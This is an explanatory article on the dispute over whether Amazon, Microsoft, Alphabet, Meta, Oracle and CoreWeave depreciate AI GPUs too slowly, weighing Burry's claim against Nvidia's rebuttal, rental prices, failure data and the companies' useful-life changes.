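# Replies to Michael Burry's claim that AI hardware is depreciated too slowly

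## What did Burry claim, and how did Nvidia answer?

Michael Burry is an American investor who became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025 he argued that the hyperscalers overestimate how long their chips will last, which makes their reported profits too high. The hyperscalers are the companies that run data centres on the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, much of it on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, sent Wall Street analysts a rebuttal within a fortnight of Burry's claim.

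### Depreciation and the life of a chip

A company that buys a machine spreads the price as an expense over the years it expects to use the machine. The yearly expense is called depreciation, and the expected period is called the useful life. Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. A company that expects the chip to last four years reports an expense of $10,000 a year, and doubling the life to eight years halves that expense. The longer life raises profit by $5,000 in each of the first four years and lowers it by $5,000 in each of the next four. The change moves no cash, because the company paid for the chip at the start.

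A chip's book value is the part of its price that the company has not yet charged as an expense. On the eight-year schedule, Rajgopal's chip still has a book value of $20,000 after four years. If the chip turns out to be worthless then, the company has to write off the $20,000 at once, which accountants call an impairment. Burry's warning to investors is that overstated profits will be followed by large write-downs.

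People who argue about how long a chip lasts can mean three different things. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, including electricity, cooling and space. Its useful life in the accounts is managers' forecast of how long the company will use it. *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a teaching case from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, asks whether a chip that works for ten years could be economically obsolete in two. It could, if newer chips did so much more work for the same electricity that nobody would pay enough for the old chip's output to cover its power bill. A five-year-old chip that still runs is therefore good evidence about physical life, but it isn't evidence about economic life unless we also know what the chip earns.

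### The post of November 2025

Burry made his claim on X on 10 November 2025. Barchart's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate, and Why Does It Matter* (2025) reproduces most of the post. He wrote that understating depreciation by extending useful lives is "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that the hyperscalers' rapidly increasing purchases of Nvidia hardware "on a 2-3 yr product cycle" gave them no reason to assume longer lives, yet all of them had done so. He also published a chart of the five companies' assumptions. According to Valens Research, it showed that the median life for servers and network equipment had risen from three years in 2020 to six years now.

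Burry estimated that depreciation would be understated by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He gave percentages for only two companies, estimating that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profits by 26.9 per cent and Meta by 20.8 per cent.

A product cycle is the time between one generation of chips and the next, which is different from a chip's useful life. Many people have since reported the claim as one about economic life, among them Friedman (2026), who gives Burry's figure as two to three years. That reading is natural, since calculating understated depreciation requires assuming a shorter life than the companies use. But Burry did not state in the post which life he had used, how fast he expected spending to grow, or how he had treated equipment other than chips. He put his longer argument in *Cassandra Unchained*, a paid newsletter that he launched later that month. An outsider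 can check whether his total is a reasonable size, but not how he calculated it.

Others have also argued that a short release cycle means a short useful life for chips. Jim Morrow, founder of the investment firm Callodine Capital, told Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, that hardware goes out of date faster as Nvidia releases chips more often. Richard Jarc, an analyst whom Roytburg also cites, puts the true economic life at one or two years. The inference is weaker than it looks, because an old chip keeps earning for as long as the price it can command covers its running costs. A better chip lowers that price, but the release schedule doesn't show by how much.

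Burry stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. On 3 November, his firm, Scion Asset Management, disclosed that it held put options on Nvidia and on the data-analytics company Palantir. A put option is a right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The two positions had a combined notional value (the value of all the shares the options cover) of $1.1 billion, but Burry said he had paid only about $10 million for each, as Parameter reported. He then deregistered the firm, so he no longer had to file such disclosures, but he wrote in late November that he still held both positions, according to Deep News' *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo, Confirms Holding Put Options* (2025). His accounting argument is linked to Nvidia's share price only indirectly, because the hyperscalers may buy fewer chips if they have to take large write-downs.

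### How a longer life changes profits

A hypothetical company starts with no servers and buys $100 billion of them every year. It charges a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase and assumes the servers will have no resale value at the end of their life. Each year's purchase adds $33.3 billion a year to depreciation with a three-year life, or $16.7 billion with a six-year life. The table shows the company's total charge in each year and how much the six-year life lowers it. The last column repeats the comparison for a company whose purchases start at $100 billion and grow by 40 per cent a year.

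| Year | Charge with three-year life ($bn) | Charge with six-year life ($bn) | Gap, level spending ($bn) | Gap, spending up 40% a year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 102.4 |
| 6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 126.7 |

Over the first three years, the longer life lowers depreciation by $100 billion and raises pre-tax profit by the same amount. The gap between the annual charges then narrows, because the servers from year one are fully depreciated on the three-year schedule but still add $16.7 billion a year on the six-year schedule. By year six the two annual charges are equal.

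The company has not given back the extra profit at that point. It values its servers at $150 billion more on its books than it would with a three-year life, and the difference remains as long as it keeps buying at the same rate. If purchases fall, the difference disappears over several years of higher depreciation charges than a three-year life would produce. If the servers prove worthless early, it disappears all at once in a write-down. Total depreciation on each server is the same under both schedules.

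A company whose spending grows fast enough can report inflated profits for a long time before the reversal shows. From year four to year six, each new purchase adds a sixth of its cost to the gap, while the purchase made three years earlier stops adding a sixth of its cost and starts subtracting a sixth. The gap therefore keeps widening only if each new purchase is more than twice the size of the one three years before, which requires spending to grow by more than about 26 per cent a year.

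The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the $176 billion. Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron* puts the 2025 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta at over $400 billion, and cites estimates that GPUs make up between 41 per cent and somewhat more than half of a data centre's cost. That implies very roughly $160 billion to $200 billion of GPUs a year. Scaling up the level-spending example gives a three-year gap of about the same size, which is close to Burry's figure. The check is crude, since it leaves out Oracle, further growth and everything the companies bought before 2026. Still, it suggests that his total is about what anyone would get by replacing six-year lives with three-year ones, and that the real disagreement is over whether three years is right. *The Economist*, whose estimate Roytburg reports, calculated in September 2025 that three-year lives would cut the five companies'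 pre-tax profits by $26 billion a year, or about 8 per cent. Burry's total averages nearly $59 billion a year, but for a later period in which the companies will own far more hardware.

### Nvidia's memo

Nvidia first answered on its earnings call that November. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so the oldest chips were somewhat less than six years old. The company then sent analysts a seven-page memo over the weekend of 22 and 23 November. The research firm Bernstein later published it in full, according to The American Bazaar.

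Nvidia wrote that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years, "based on real-world longevity ...". It said A100s still run at high utilisation, "generate strong contribution margins" and keep their economic value "well beyond the 2-3 years claimed by some commentators". In another passage, which Zitron reproduces, Nvidia said some customers had lengthened their estimates because GPUs had stayed "useful and profitable" for longer than those customers first expected, often for at least six years.

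Contribution margin is revenue minus the costs that vary with use, which for a GPU are mostly running costs. It excludes the price of the chip. Suppose that Rajgopal's $40,000 chip, depreciated over eight years, brings in $3,000 in its sixth year and costs $1,000 to run. Its contribution is $2,000, so the owner is better off keeping it running. But the depreciation charge for that year is $5,000, so the chip makes a reported loss of $3,000. Nvidia's statement, if true, is good evidence that the economic life of an A100 is longer than three years, contrary to the claim that such chips are finished after two or three. It does not show how much they earn in their later years compared with what they cost.

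Nvidia gave no figures for utilisation or margins in these passages, and it was describing chips that mostly belong to its customers. No A100 had been in service for six years by November 2025, so the remark about six years or more must be based on older models or on expectation.

### Burry's reply

Burry said on 24 November that he stood by his analysis (Bloomberg, *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back*, 2025), and he answered at more length in his newsletter the next day. Briefly's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says Nvidia's memo was 'disappointing'* quotes him calling the memo "one straw man after another". His first complaint was that he had never accused Nvidia of stretching the depreciation of its own equipment. "No one cares about Nvidia's own depreciation," he wrote. He describes his claim fairly, since Nvidia designs chips and owns comparatively little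 equipment, but this complaint doesn't answer the passages above, which are about customers' depreciation schedules.

His answer about the A100 is stronger. He said he was worried about newer chips, which could become functionally obsolete between 2026 and 2028. Sherwood News had made a similar point in response to the original post, writing that the A100's longevity does not guarantee the same for later generations. Nvidia sold the A100 for about two years before its successor, the H100, arrived, and it has since moved to releasing a new generation every year. But Burry's answer made his claim hard to test when he made it, because evidence about how long old chips last cannot refute a forecast about new ones.

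Burry also argues that full data centres do not show that the depreciation schedules are right, because a customer can keep an old chip busy all day and still not earn back what it cost. MBI Deep Dives' *The Depreciation Battleground*, by an investor who says he is on the other side of Burry's bet, explains the reasoning. Each new generation of chips does more work for the same total cost of ownership, which includes power as well as purchase price. If the improvement is large enough, a data centre does better by replacing working chips than by keeping them.

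The same investor is not persuaded. He expects chips to move to less demanding tasks as they age, from training the most advanced models to running finished ones, and then to bulk jobs that can wait. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said in a podcast interview that he did not want to get stuck with too much of one chip generation, because later ones would need different power and cooling. Burry took this as a sign that Microsoft's six-year life for servers is a fiction. The MBI writer took it as ordinary caution about buying everything at once, which seems the more natural reading, since Nadella was talking about what to build and when. The writer does concede that if a GPU earns most of its money in its first three years, equal yearly charges are too low at the start and overstate early profits, even if the chip works for all six years.

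Burry kept to his case in 2026. In the opening of *The Heretic's Guide to AI's Stars Part III* (Burry, 2026), published in May, he wrote that Nvidia sells to a few large buyers and that a phase of training and benchmarking "that will not last" is distorting their own demand. Although he wasn't writing about depreciation there, the point bears on it, because if that phase ends, there will be less work for the chips that companies bought to serve it, and their economic lives will be shorter. *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) reports that in November 2026, when the exit of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had unsettled Wall Street, Burry was more concerned with how Nvidia's biggest customers account for the cost of their chips. At the end of that month, Rajgopal still gave Burry's estimate as $176 billion, and contrasted it with Nadella's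 remark on 18 November that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

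## Do older GPUs still earn enough to justify long useful lives?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, and developers generally want the newest chips for it. Answering users' requests with a finished model, called inference, involves smaller jobs, many of which run well enough on slower hardware. People who defend six-year lives therefore expect GPUs to move to lighter work as they age.

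In a December 2025 note, summarised in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), the research firm Alpine Macro gave three reasons for thinking that fears about depreciation are overstated. First, software released with new chips also speeds up old ones, and can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally. Second, demand for inference will grow much faster than demand for training, and a company can often make up for slower chips in inference by using more of them. Third, Chinese buyers want far more AI chips than they can get at home, and the black market will supply them where governments forbid the trade.

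Nvidia and Microsoft make the software argument too. According to Stocktwits, Colette Kress said in November 2025 that A100s were still running at full utilisation, and she credited CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Rajgopal reports that Satya Nadella said a year later, at the DealBook Summit in New York, that software keeps old hardware productive. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said Microsoft can follow behind the most advanced models with far less computing power. But better software usually speeds up new chips as well, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between old and new. Software support also ends eventually. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100, the A100's predecessor, from the latest version of CUDA, eight years after launching it. Nvidia decides when to end support, and it earns more when customers replace their chips.

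The inference argument is sound as far as it goes, but chips don't move from training to inference as neatly as it suggests. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis in spring 2026, reports that the newest systems are best at inference for some very large models, while H100s can still be the best value for training. That helps the case for long lives, because an old chip with several possible uses is less exposed if demand for one of them disappears. The Chinese demand helps a hyperscaler's case much less, because a hyperscaler can hardly base its accounts on selling to smugglers.

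### Breakdowns and retirements

Some people say a heavily used GPU physically lasts only one to three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer. Another common figure, a 9 per cent annual failure rate, comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory caused another 72, or about nine a year for every hundred GPUs. But Meta was counting interruptions, and engineers can clear most memory errors with a restart.

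Counts of chips that operators actually replaced are much lower. The operators of Delta, a cluster at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, replaced a total of six GPUs among 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Zeoli gives the annual rates as 0.36 per cent for the A100 and 0.82 per cent for the H100. The H100 rate must rest on only two replacements, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4 per cent of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but can't correct. Even if 1 per cent of chips failed each year, 94 in every hundred would still be working after six years.

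Cloud companies have also kept older models available for years. According to a passage quoted in Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation*, Microsoft's Azure cloud announced that it would retire its K80s and P100s in August and September 2023. Nvidia had launched those chips between 2014 and 2016, and the passage puts their service lives at seven to nine years. Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, after seven and a half to eight years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026, after nine years by Zeoli's count. He puts the K80's age at about seven when it left both clouds. The counts vary a little, probably because some start at the chip's launch and others when a cloud first offered it.

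These are the ages of models, and many of the individual chips were younger. For example, a cloud company that bought V100s in 2020 and retired them in September 2025 used them for five years. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with a life of two or three years, unless something has changed since those chips were new. Ornn and Zeoli both argue that old chips lose value because better ones become available, not because they break down, and Burry is also worried about obsolescence. To test that, we need to know what old chips earn.

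### What an old chip earns

GPU rental prices fell for two years, which supported Burry's claim. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023, according to Zeoli. The spot price, for rentals that start immediately without a long commitment, fell to $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. In June 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut prices for its A100s, H100s and H200s (a later Hopper chip) by as much as 45 per cent, according to ARPU's *GPUs as Collateral*. By October a one-year H100 contract cost about $1.70 an hour.

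The AWS cuts are evidence of obsolescence, but renting out older GPUs can still be profitable after a large cut if the original price was high. AWS launched the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and a 45 per cent cut would bring that to about $2.26. ARPU also quotes a joke by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that once Blackwell chips were shipping "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the generation before Blackwell, which Huang was selling at the time, so the joke is weak evidence about the rental market.

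Kress made her statement about full utilisation a month after the $1.70 low. According to SemiAnalysis, chips could be in use and still cheap to rent because, before late 2025, cloud companies had plenty of GPUs and competed on price to keep them occupied.

Most people had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, but the rent on a one-year contract rose almost 40 per cent, to $2.35, by March 2026. By then half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left to rent, and customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis bases its rent index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, and checks the answers against actual deals. It also arranges some rentals and sells its data to investors, so it benefits when the market is busy, though its index also recorded the earlier fall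 in rents.

CoreWeave, the best known of the neoclouds (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs), said in 2025 that it had rented H100s out again at close to their old price. In early 2026 it reported rising prices for A100s, H100s and H200s. In August 2026 it disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip. CoreWeave has an incentive to publicise its best renewals, but a signed contract is stronger evidence than a forecast because a customer has agreed to pay. The contract shows that a customer expects to have work for A100s in 2029, but not how much that customer is paying for them.

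More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Zeoli gives an H100 spot price of $2.75 on 14 September 2026. In November Carmen Li, chief executive of Silicon Data, which publishes daily GPU rental benchmarks, said that rents for some older chips were rising as new generations arrived. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) treats her remark as evidence against Burry, although the remark gives only the direction of rents, not their level.

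On 17 November 2026, Kress told analysts that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese report of the call. She was by then Nvidia's interim chief executive as well as its finance chief (Associated Press, *Who is Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO?*, 2026). She attributed the higher prices to growing use. The price of a token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, and customers had responded by using far more of them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, was processing 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier. But "up to twice" describes only the best renewals, and most could have been much lower. Nvidia also wants its customers to believe that its chips hold their value, just as it wanted them to believe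 in 2025 that Blackwell had made Hopper obsolete.

### Recovering the price of a chip

Suppose a company pays $40,000 for an H100, including its share of the server and network, and rents it out 85 per cent of the time, or 7,446 hours a year. To recover the price in six years, the company must earn about $0.90 an hour after running costs, or $1.79 to recover it in three. Zeoli puts running costs at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is for power and most of the rest for data-centre space. The rent must therefore average about $1.30 an hour to recover the price in six years, or $2.19 to recover it in three.

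The table applies this to the three most recent H100 rents. The fourth column assumes a constant rent, and the last assumes an 18 per cent drop at the end of each year, the average rate at which Zeoli finds A100 rents have fallen since 2020.

| H100 rent | Dollars an hour | After running costs | Years to recover $40,000, level rent | Years to recover $40,000, rent falling 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
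| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 4.1 | never |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | 1.95 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Spot, September 2026 | 2.75 | 2.35 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

When Burry wrote his post, the latest rent was high enough to break even over six years but far too low to do so over three. Anyone who agreed with him that chips last about three years should not have bought an H100 for $40,000 at that rent. By March 2026, the rent was high enough to break even over either period. The spot price in the last row is even higher, but it isn't quite comparable because short rentals leave more idle time between customers. The $0.40 cost is probably also too low, because it leaves out staff and interest, and Zeoli uses the same figure for the A100, which draws less power than an H100.

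Companies that bought H100s early recovered their costs more easily. Zeoli calculates the returns on a $40,000 H100 bought in the second half of 2023 and rented at spot prices 70 per cent of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, recovering its purchase price in about a year and a half. This example is favourable because it assumes spot prices, while most GPU rental is on contracts of six months or longer. If customers were renewing two- and three-year-old contracts at unchanged rates when the market price was $2.35, many of those contracts had probably started well below the 2023 spot price of $8. The owners of those GPUs would have needed closer to three years to recover the purchase price.

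### When is a chip worth switching off?

Earning back the purchase price is harder than covering the running cost, and it decides whether the chip was a good investment. But the owner has already spent the $40,000, so the decision to keep the chip running depends only on whether the rent exceeds the running cost. That comparison matters more for depreciation because it determines how long the company will use the chip.

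The two tests can give opposite results. In the first row of the table, with rents falling by 18 per cent a year, the H100 brings in only about $31,000 over six years, and the company loses about $9,000 on it. Yet in the sixth year the chip still rents for about $0.63 an hour, comfortably above the running cost, so the company is right to keep it on and a six-year life is accurate. Rajgopal makes the same distinction when he writes that a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still have made a bad investment.

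The A100 easily passes the lower test, which is whether rent covers the cost of running the chip. Zeoli reports rents of $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026, six years after launch, against the same running cost of about $0.40 an hour. Those rents would have to fall by more than half before switching off an A100 saved money.

The cost of running an old chip should also include the value of whatever else the owner could do with the same space and power. When a customer offered Damien Lucas, chief executive of the French cloud company Scaleway, a couple of thousand V100s for free, his company compared their output with the energy and space they would use and found it cheaper to buy H100s. ARPU, which repeats the story from a trade publication, cites it as evidence that chips go out of date at "a terrifying speed". But the offer came about a year before the original report, when the V100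 had been on the market for roughly seven years, so the story is compatible with a six-year life.

That cost can be large. On the November 2026 call, Kress supposed that a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes in nearly $50 billion a year. If each H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a gigawatt of them rented at $2.35 an hour for 85 per cent of the time would take in about $12.5 billion. Kress was describing new systems, which Nvidia sells and the owner would have to pay for before earning anything. Even so, a company that has run out of power might remove H100s that still cover their running costs several times over. A power shortage can therefore shorten the lives of old GPUs, even though a chip shortage lengthens them.

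### How long will the shortage last?

For now the shortage of chips seems to matter more, and it is the main reason for caution about the high rents of 2026. Rents rose partly because people began to use AI agents and video generators heavily, but SemiAnalysis also describes a squeeze on supply. Memory prices rose so fast in early 2026 that server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres as a result. H100 owners benefited because less new capacity was built. Rajgopal warns that a price taken during a shortage or a glut can be misleading in either direction, which applies to both the $1.70 of October 2025 and the $2.35 that followed.

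New supply is coming quickly. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 per cent on the year before. Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell, brought in about $20 billion of that in its first quarter of volume shipments (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Duprey thinks Vera Rubin could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips, so he doesn't treat rising rents as settling the accounting question. So far the new supply hasn't had that effect. Kress said rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60 per cent since its launch, so the newer chips that Burry said he was worried about were also gaining value in late 2026.

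In August 2026 Kress said she expected supply to remain a constraint at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year, around January 2028. If she is right, the first H100s will be about five years old before the shortage ends, and most of them will have been useful for a good length of time. But the hyperscalers have spent much more on chips they bought later. A GPU that goes into service at the end of 2026 with a six-year life has to stay useful until the end of 2032, and nearly five of those years come after January 2028, when market conditions are unknown.

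## What useful lives do cloud companies use, and why did Amazon shorten some?

The large cloud companies now usually assign servers a useful life of six years. Meta uses 5.5 years for most of its servers. Amazon moved to six years in 2024, but a year later it returned to five for some equipment, citing AI as the reason.

The table shows the useful lives in each company's latest annual report and the most recent change to them. The figures for CoreWeave and the range for Meta come from a newsletter article, Sean (2026), *GPU Depreciation Explained*.

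| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for a subset | Subset cut from six years to five, January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four years to six, July 2022 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Lengthened by a year or two, 2023 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 years, January 2025 |
| Oracle | Six years | Lengthened since 2020 |
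| CoreWeave | Six years | Five years to six, January 2023 |

None of these companies reports a useful life for GPUs alone. They group GPUs with ordinary servers and network equipment such as switches. Microsoft's annual report (2026) gives only a range of two to six years, so an outsider can't tell where in that range its GPUs fall. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* uses the phrase "generally over a period of six years", which leaves room for exceptions.

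Some of the six-year lives date from before companies bought GPUs on today's scale. Microsoft made its change four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes Microsoft's explanation that advances in technology and software let it run its equipment more efficiently. Alphabet's change in 2023 raised its earnings forecast for that year by $3 billion, according to Elder's *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*. Both companies must have relied mostly on their experience with conventional servers. Six years may still be right for GPUs, and the companies review their estimates regularly. Elder adds that outsiders cannot know why Alphabet is so optimistic, because it and its peers disclose very little about depreciation.

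The amounts that depend on the estimate are growing quickly. Oracle's computers, network equipment and other machinery had cost it $59.6 billion by the end of May 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Depreciation on that amount would be about $10 billion a year over six years, or about $20 billion a year over three. Oracle also had $40 billion of assets under construction, mostly servers, network equipment and building improvements, which it will start depreciating when it puts them to use. Elder reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet could charge more than $680 billion of depreciation over four years. That forecast covers all the depreciation the companies will report, so it isn't comparable to Burry's $176 billion, which is the depreciation he thinks they will leave out. Elder nonetheless calls the forecast higher than Burry's estimate.

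### Amazon's longer lives and the 2025 cut

Amazon lengthened the useful life of its servers more than once before it shortened any. In January 2022 it extended servers from four years to five and networking equipment from five years to six, citing improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre designs. The change lowered its depreciation by $3.6 billion that year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which collects passages from Amazon's filings. In January 2024 Amazon extended servers from five years to six, which lowered that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion and raised net income by $2.5 billion.

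Amazon partly reversed the 2024 extension on 1 January 2025, when it cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. The change followed a new study that Amazon completed in the last quarter of 2024. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attributes the cut to "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI and machine learning. The cut increased depreciation by $1.4 billion in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion, mainly at AWS.

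Amazon has not said what is in the subset, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the subset's size. Moving a new server from a six-year life to a five-year one raises the yearly charge by a thirtieth of the server's cost. Hudson Labs' quarterly figures show the extra depreciation growing from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $392 million in the third, which leaves about $500 million for the fourth. At that rate, the change adds $2 billion a year to depreciation, which corresponds to roughly $60 billion of new equipment. The true figure is lower if much of the equipment was already a few years old, because the change raises the yearly charge on an older server by more.

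Amazon had expected about $0.7 billion of the 2025 effect to come from equipment it already owned at the end of 2024, so about half of the eventual $1.4 billion came from equipment it bought during the year. Amazon was still buying large amounts of the equipment it expected to age faster, which suggests that much of that equipment is AI hardware.

### Early retirements and heavy equipment

Amazon also decided in 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment early. A company that does this must charge the equipment's remaining book value over the shorter time left. Amazon charged about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024 and expected to charge about $600 million more in 2025. In the note to its 2024 accounts, *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures*, Amazon gives the same explanation for the early retirements as for the shorter useful lives.

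The retirements are awkward for people who defend six-year lives. Amazon had lengthened its servers' lives to six years in January 2024, and before the end of that year it had decided to retire some equipment early. But it did not say that the retired machines were GPUs. They may have been ordinary servers taking up power and space that Amazon wanted for AI. If so, AI was shortening the lives of the machines around the GPUs, and the retirements are weak evidence of how long the GPUs themselves will last.

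In the same note, Amazon lengthened the life of certain heavy equipment from ten years to thirteen, which it expected to add about $0.9 billion to operating income in 2025. It expected the shorter server lives and the early retirements to reduce operating income by about $1.3 billion in total. The net reduction for Amazon as a whole was about $0.4 billion, so an investor who looked only at total profit could easily have missed the change to servers. The gain from heavy equipment went mainly to the North American and international retail segments, through the cost of running warehouses, while the server charges fell mainly on AWS. AWS's results therefore showed the server charges without the offset, which is a reason to doubt that Amazon lengthened one life to offset the shortening of the other.

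### How far Amazon's cut supports Burry

Burry was right that all five hyperscalers had since 2020 lengthened the useful lives they assign to their equipment, but Amazon had started to shorten some of those lives again more than ten months before his post. Its managers, who know far more about their servers than any outsider does, had concluded that AI was making some of the equipment obsolete sooner.

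Amazon's cut from six years to five is much smaller than the one Burry's argument calls for. It applied to only part of Amazon's equipment, and it raised yearly depreciation on that equipment by only a fifth as much as a cut to three years would have. A $40,000 chip depreciates by $6,667 a year over six years, $8,000 over five and $13,333 over three. If Amazon's engineers had thought that AI servers would be worthless after three years, they probably would not have settled on five.

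If Amazon had always depreciated its servers over three years, AWS would still have made a profit in the first quarter of 2026, but possibly only about half the one it reported. AWS reported $14.2 billion of operating income after $7.3 billion of depreciation, according to Hudson Labs. Three-year lives could at most have doubled that depreciation, because they double the charge on newer servers and remove it from older ones. Operating income would therefore have been at least $6.9 billion.

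### Meta's longer life

Meta did the opposite at the same time, completing a review in January 2025 and raising the useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. It told investors to expect the change to reduce 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, based on equipment already in service. The reported reduction was $2.92 billion, which added $2.59 billion to net income, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

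Meta and Amazon changed their useful lives in opposite directions, but that doesn't mean one of them must have been wrong, since they started from different estimates and ended up closer together. Meta went from five years to 5.5 for most of its equipment. Amazon had been using six years, and it switched to five for some of its equipment and kept six for the rest.

They also use their servers differently. Amazon rents out much of its computing power to customers who can ask for newer chips or go elsewhere. Meta uses most of its servers for its own services, so it can move an old GPU to an easier job without having to find anyone who will pay for it. That could justify a longer life at Meta for the same chip. (Companies may lawfully make different estimates for similar equipment if they use it differently.)

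Even so, Meta's change fits Burry's description better than the earlier extensions do. When Microsoft extended its useful lives in 2022, it could cite years of experience with ordinary servers. Meta extended its own when it was already buying GPUs in very large numbers, and in the same month that Amazon shortened some useful lives because of AI. The extra half-year also raised Meta's reported profit considerably. This doesn't show that 5.5 years is too long, but Meta's choice needs more justification than Amazon's.

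### Microsoft's buildings

Microsoft also lengthened some useful lives in 2026, but for buildings rather than chips. On 29 July Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that Microsoft was raising the life of its data centres and office buildings from 15 years to 25. She expected only a minimal benefit to operating income over the following year. The change had a larger effect on reported capital spending because of how companies account for leases.

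Microsoft leases many of its data centres. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining economic life is a finance lease, which the tenant accounts for much as if it had bought the building with borrowed money. Many companies set the threshold at 75 per cent of that life. Other leases are usually operating leases, which are treated more like ordinary rent. Microsoft counts finance leases, but not operating leases, in its capital spending. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year life, so a longer estimate of the building's life can make the same lease an operating lease instead of a finance lease.

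As a result, Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion without any change in its plans, CFO Dive reported. Investors who compare the new figure with earlier ones could mistake the difference for a cut in planned spending. Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, did not consider the change controversial. A useful life of 25 years is not unusual for a building, and Alphabet depreciates its data centres and offices over seven to 40 years.

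Hood said that short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and other processors, made up about two-thirds of the $41 billion that Microsoft spent in the quarter to June 2026. Microsoft did not change the useful lives of these chips, so its decision about buildings does not support either side of the dispute.

Hood gave another, more relevant answer on the call when an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry turned out to have built too much. She said chips are the largest part of the cost and have relatively short lead times, so Microsoft could buy fewer of them. That would protect its cash, but Microsoft would still have to depreciate the chips it already owned. If it had set their useful lives too long, the problem would start to show when buying slowed.

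### CoreWeave, its lenders and Nvidia

The choice of useful life matters more to CoreWeave than to the hyperscalers, because renting out GPUs is its main business and it has no advertising or software profits to absorb a higher depreciation charge. CoreWeave moved from five years to six in January 2023. Sean reports that this lowered its expenses for the year by only $20 million, but the company was small then, and the six-year life now applies to far more chips.

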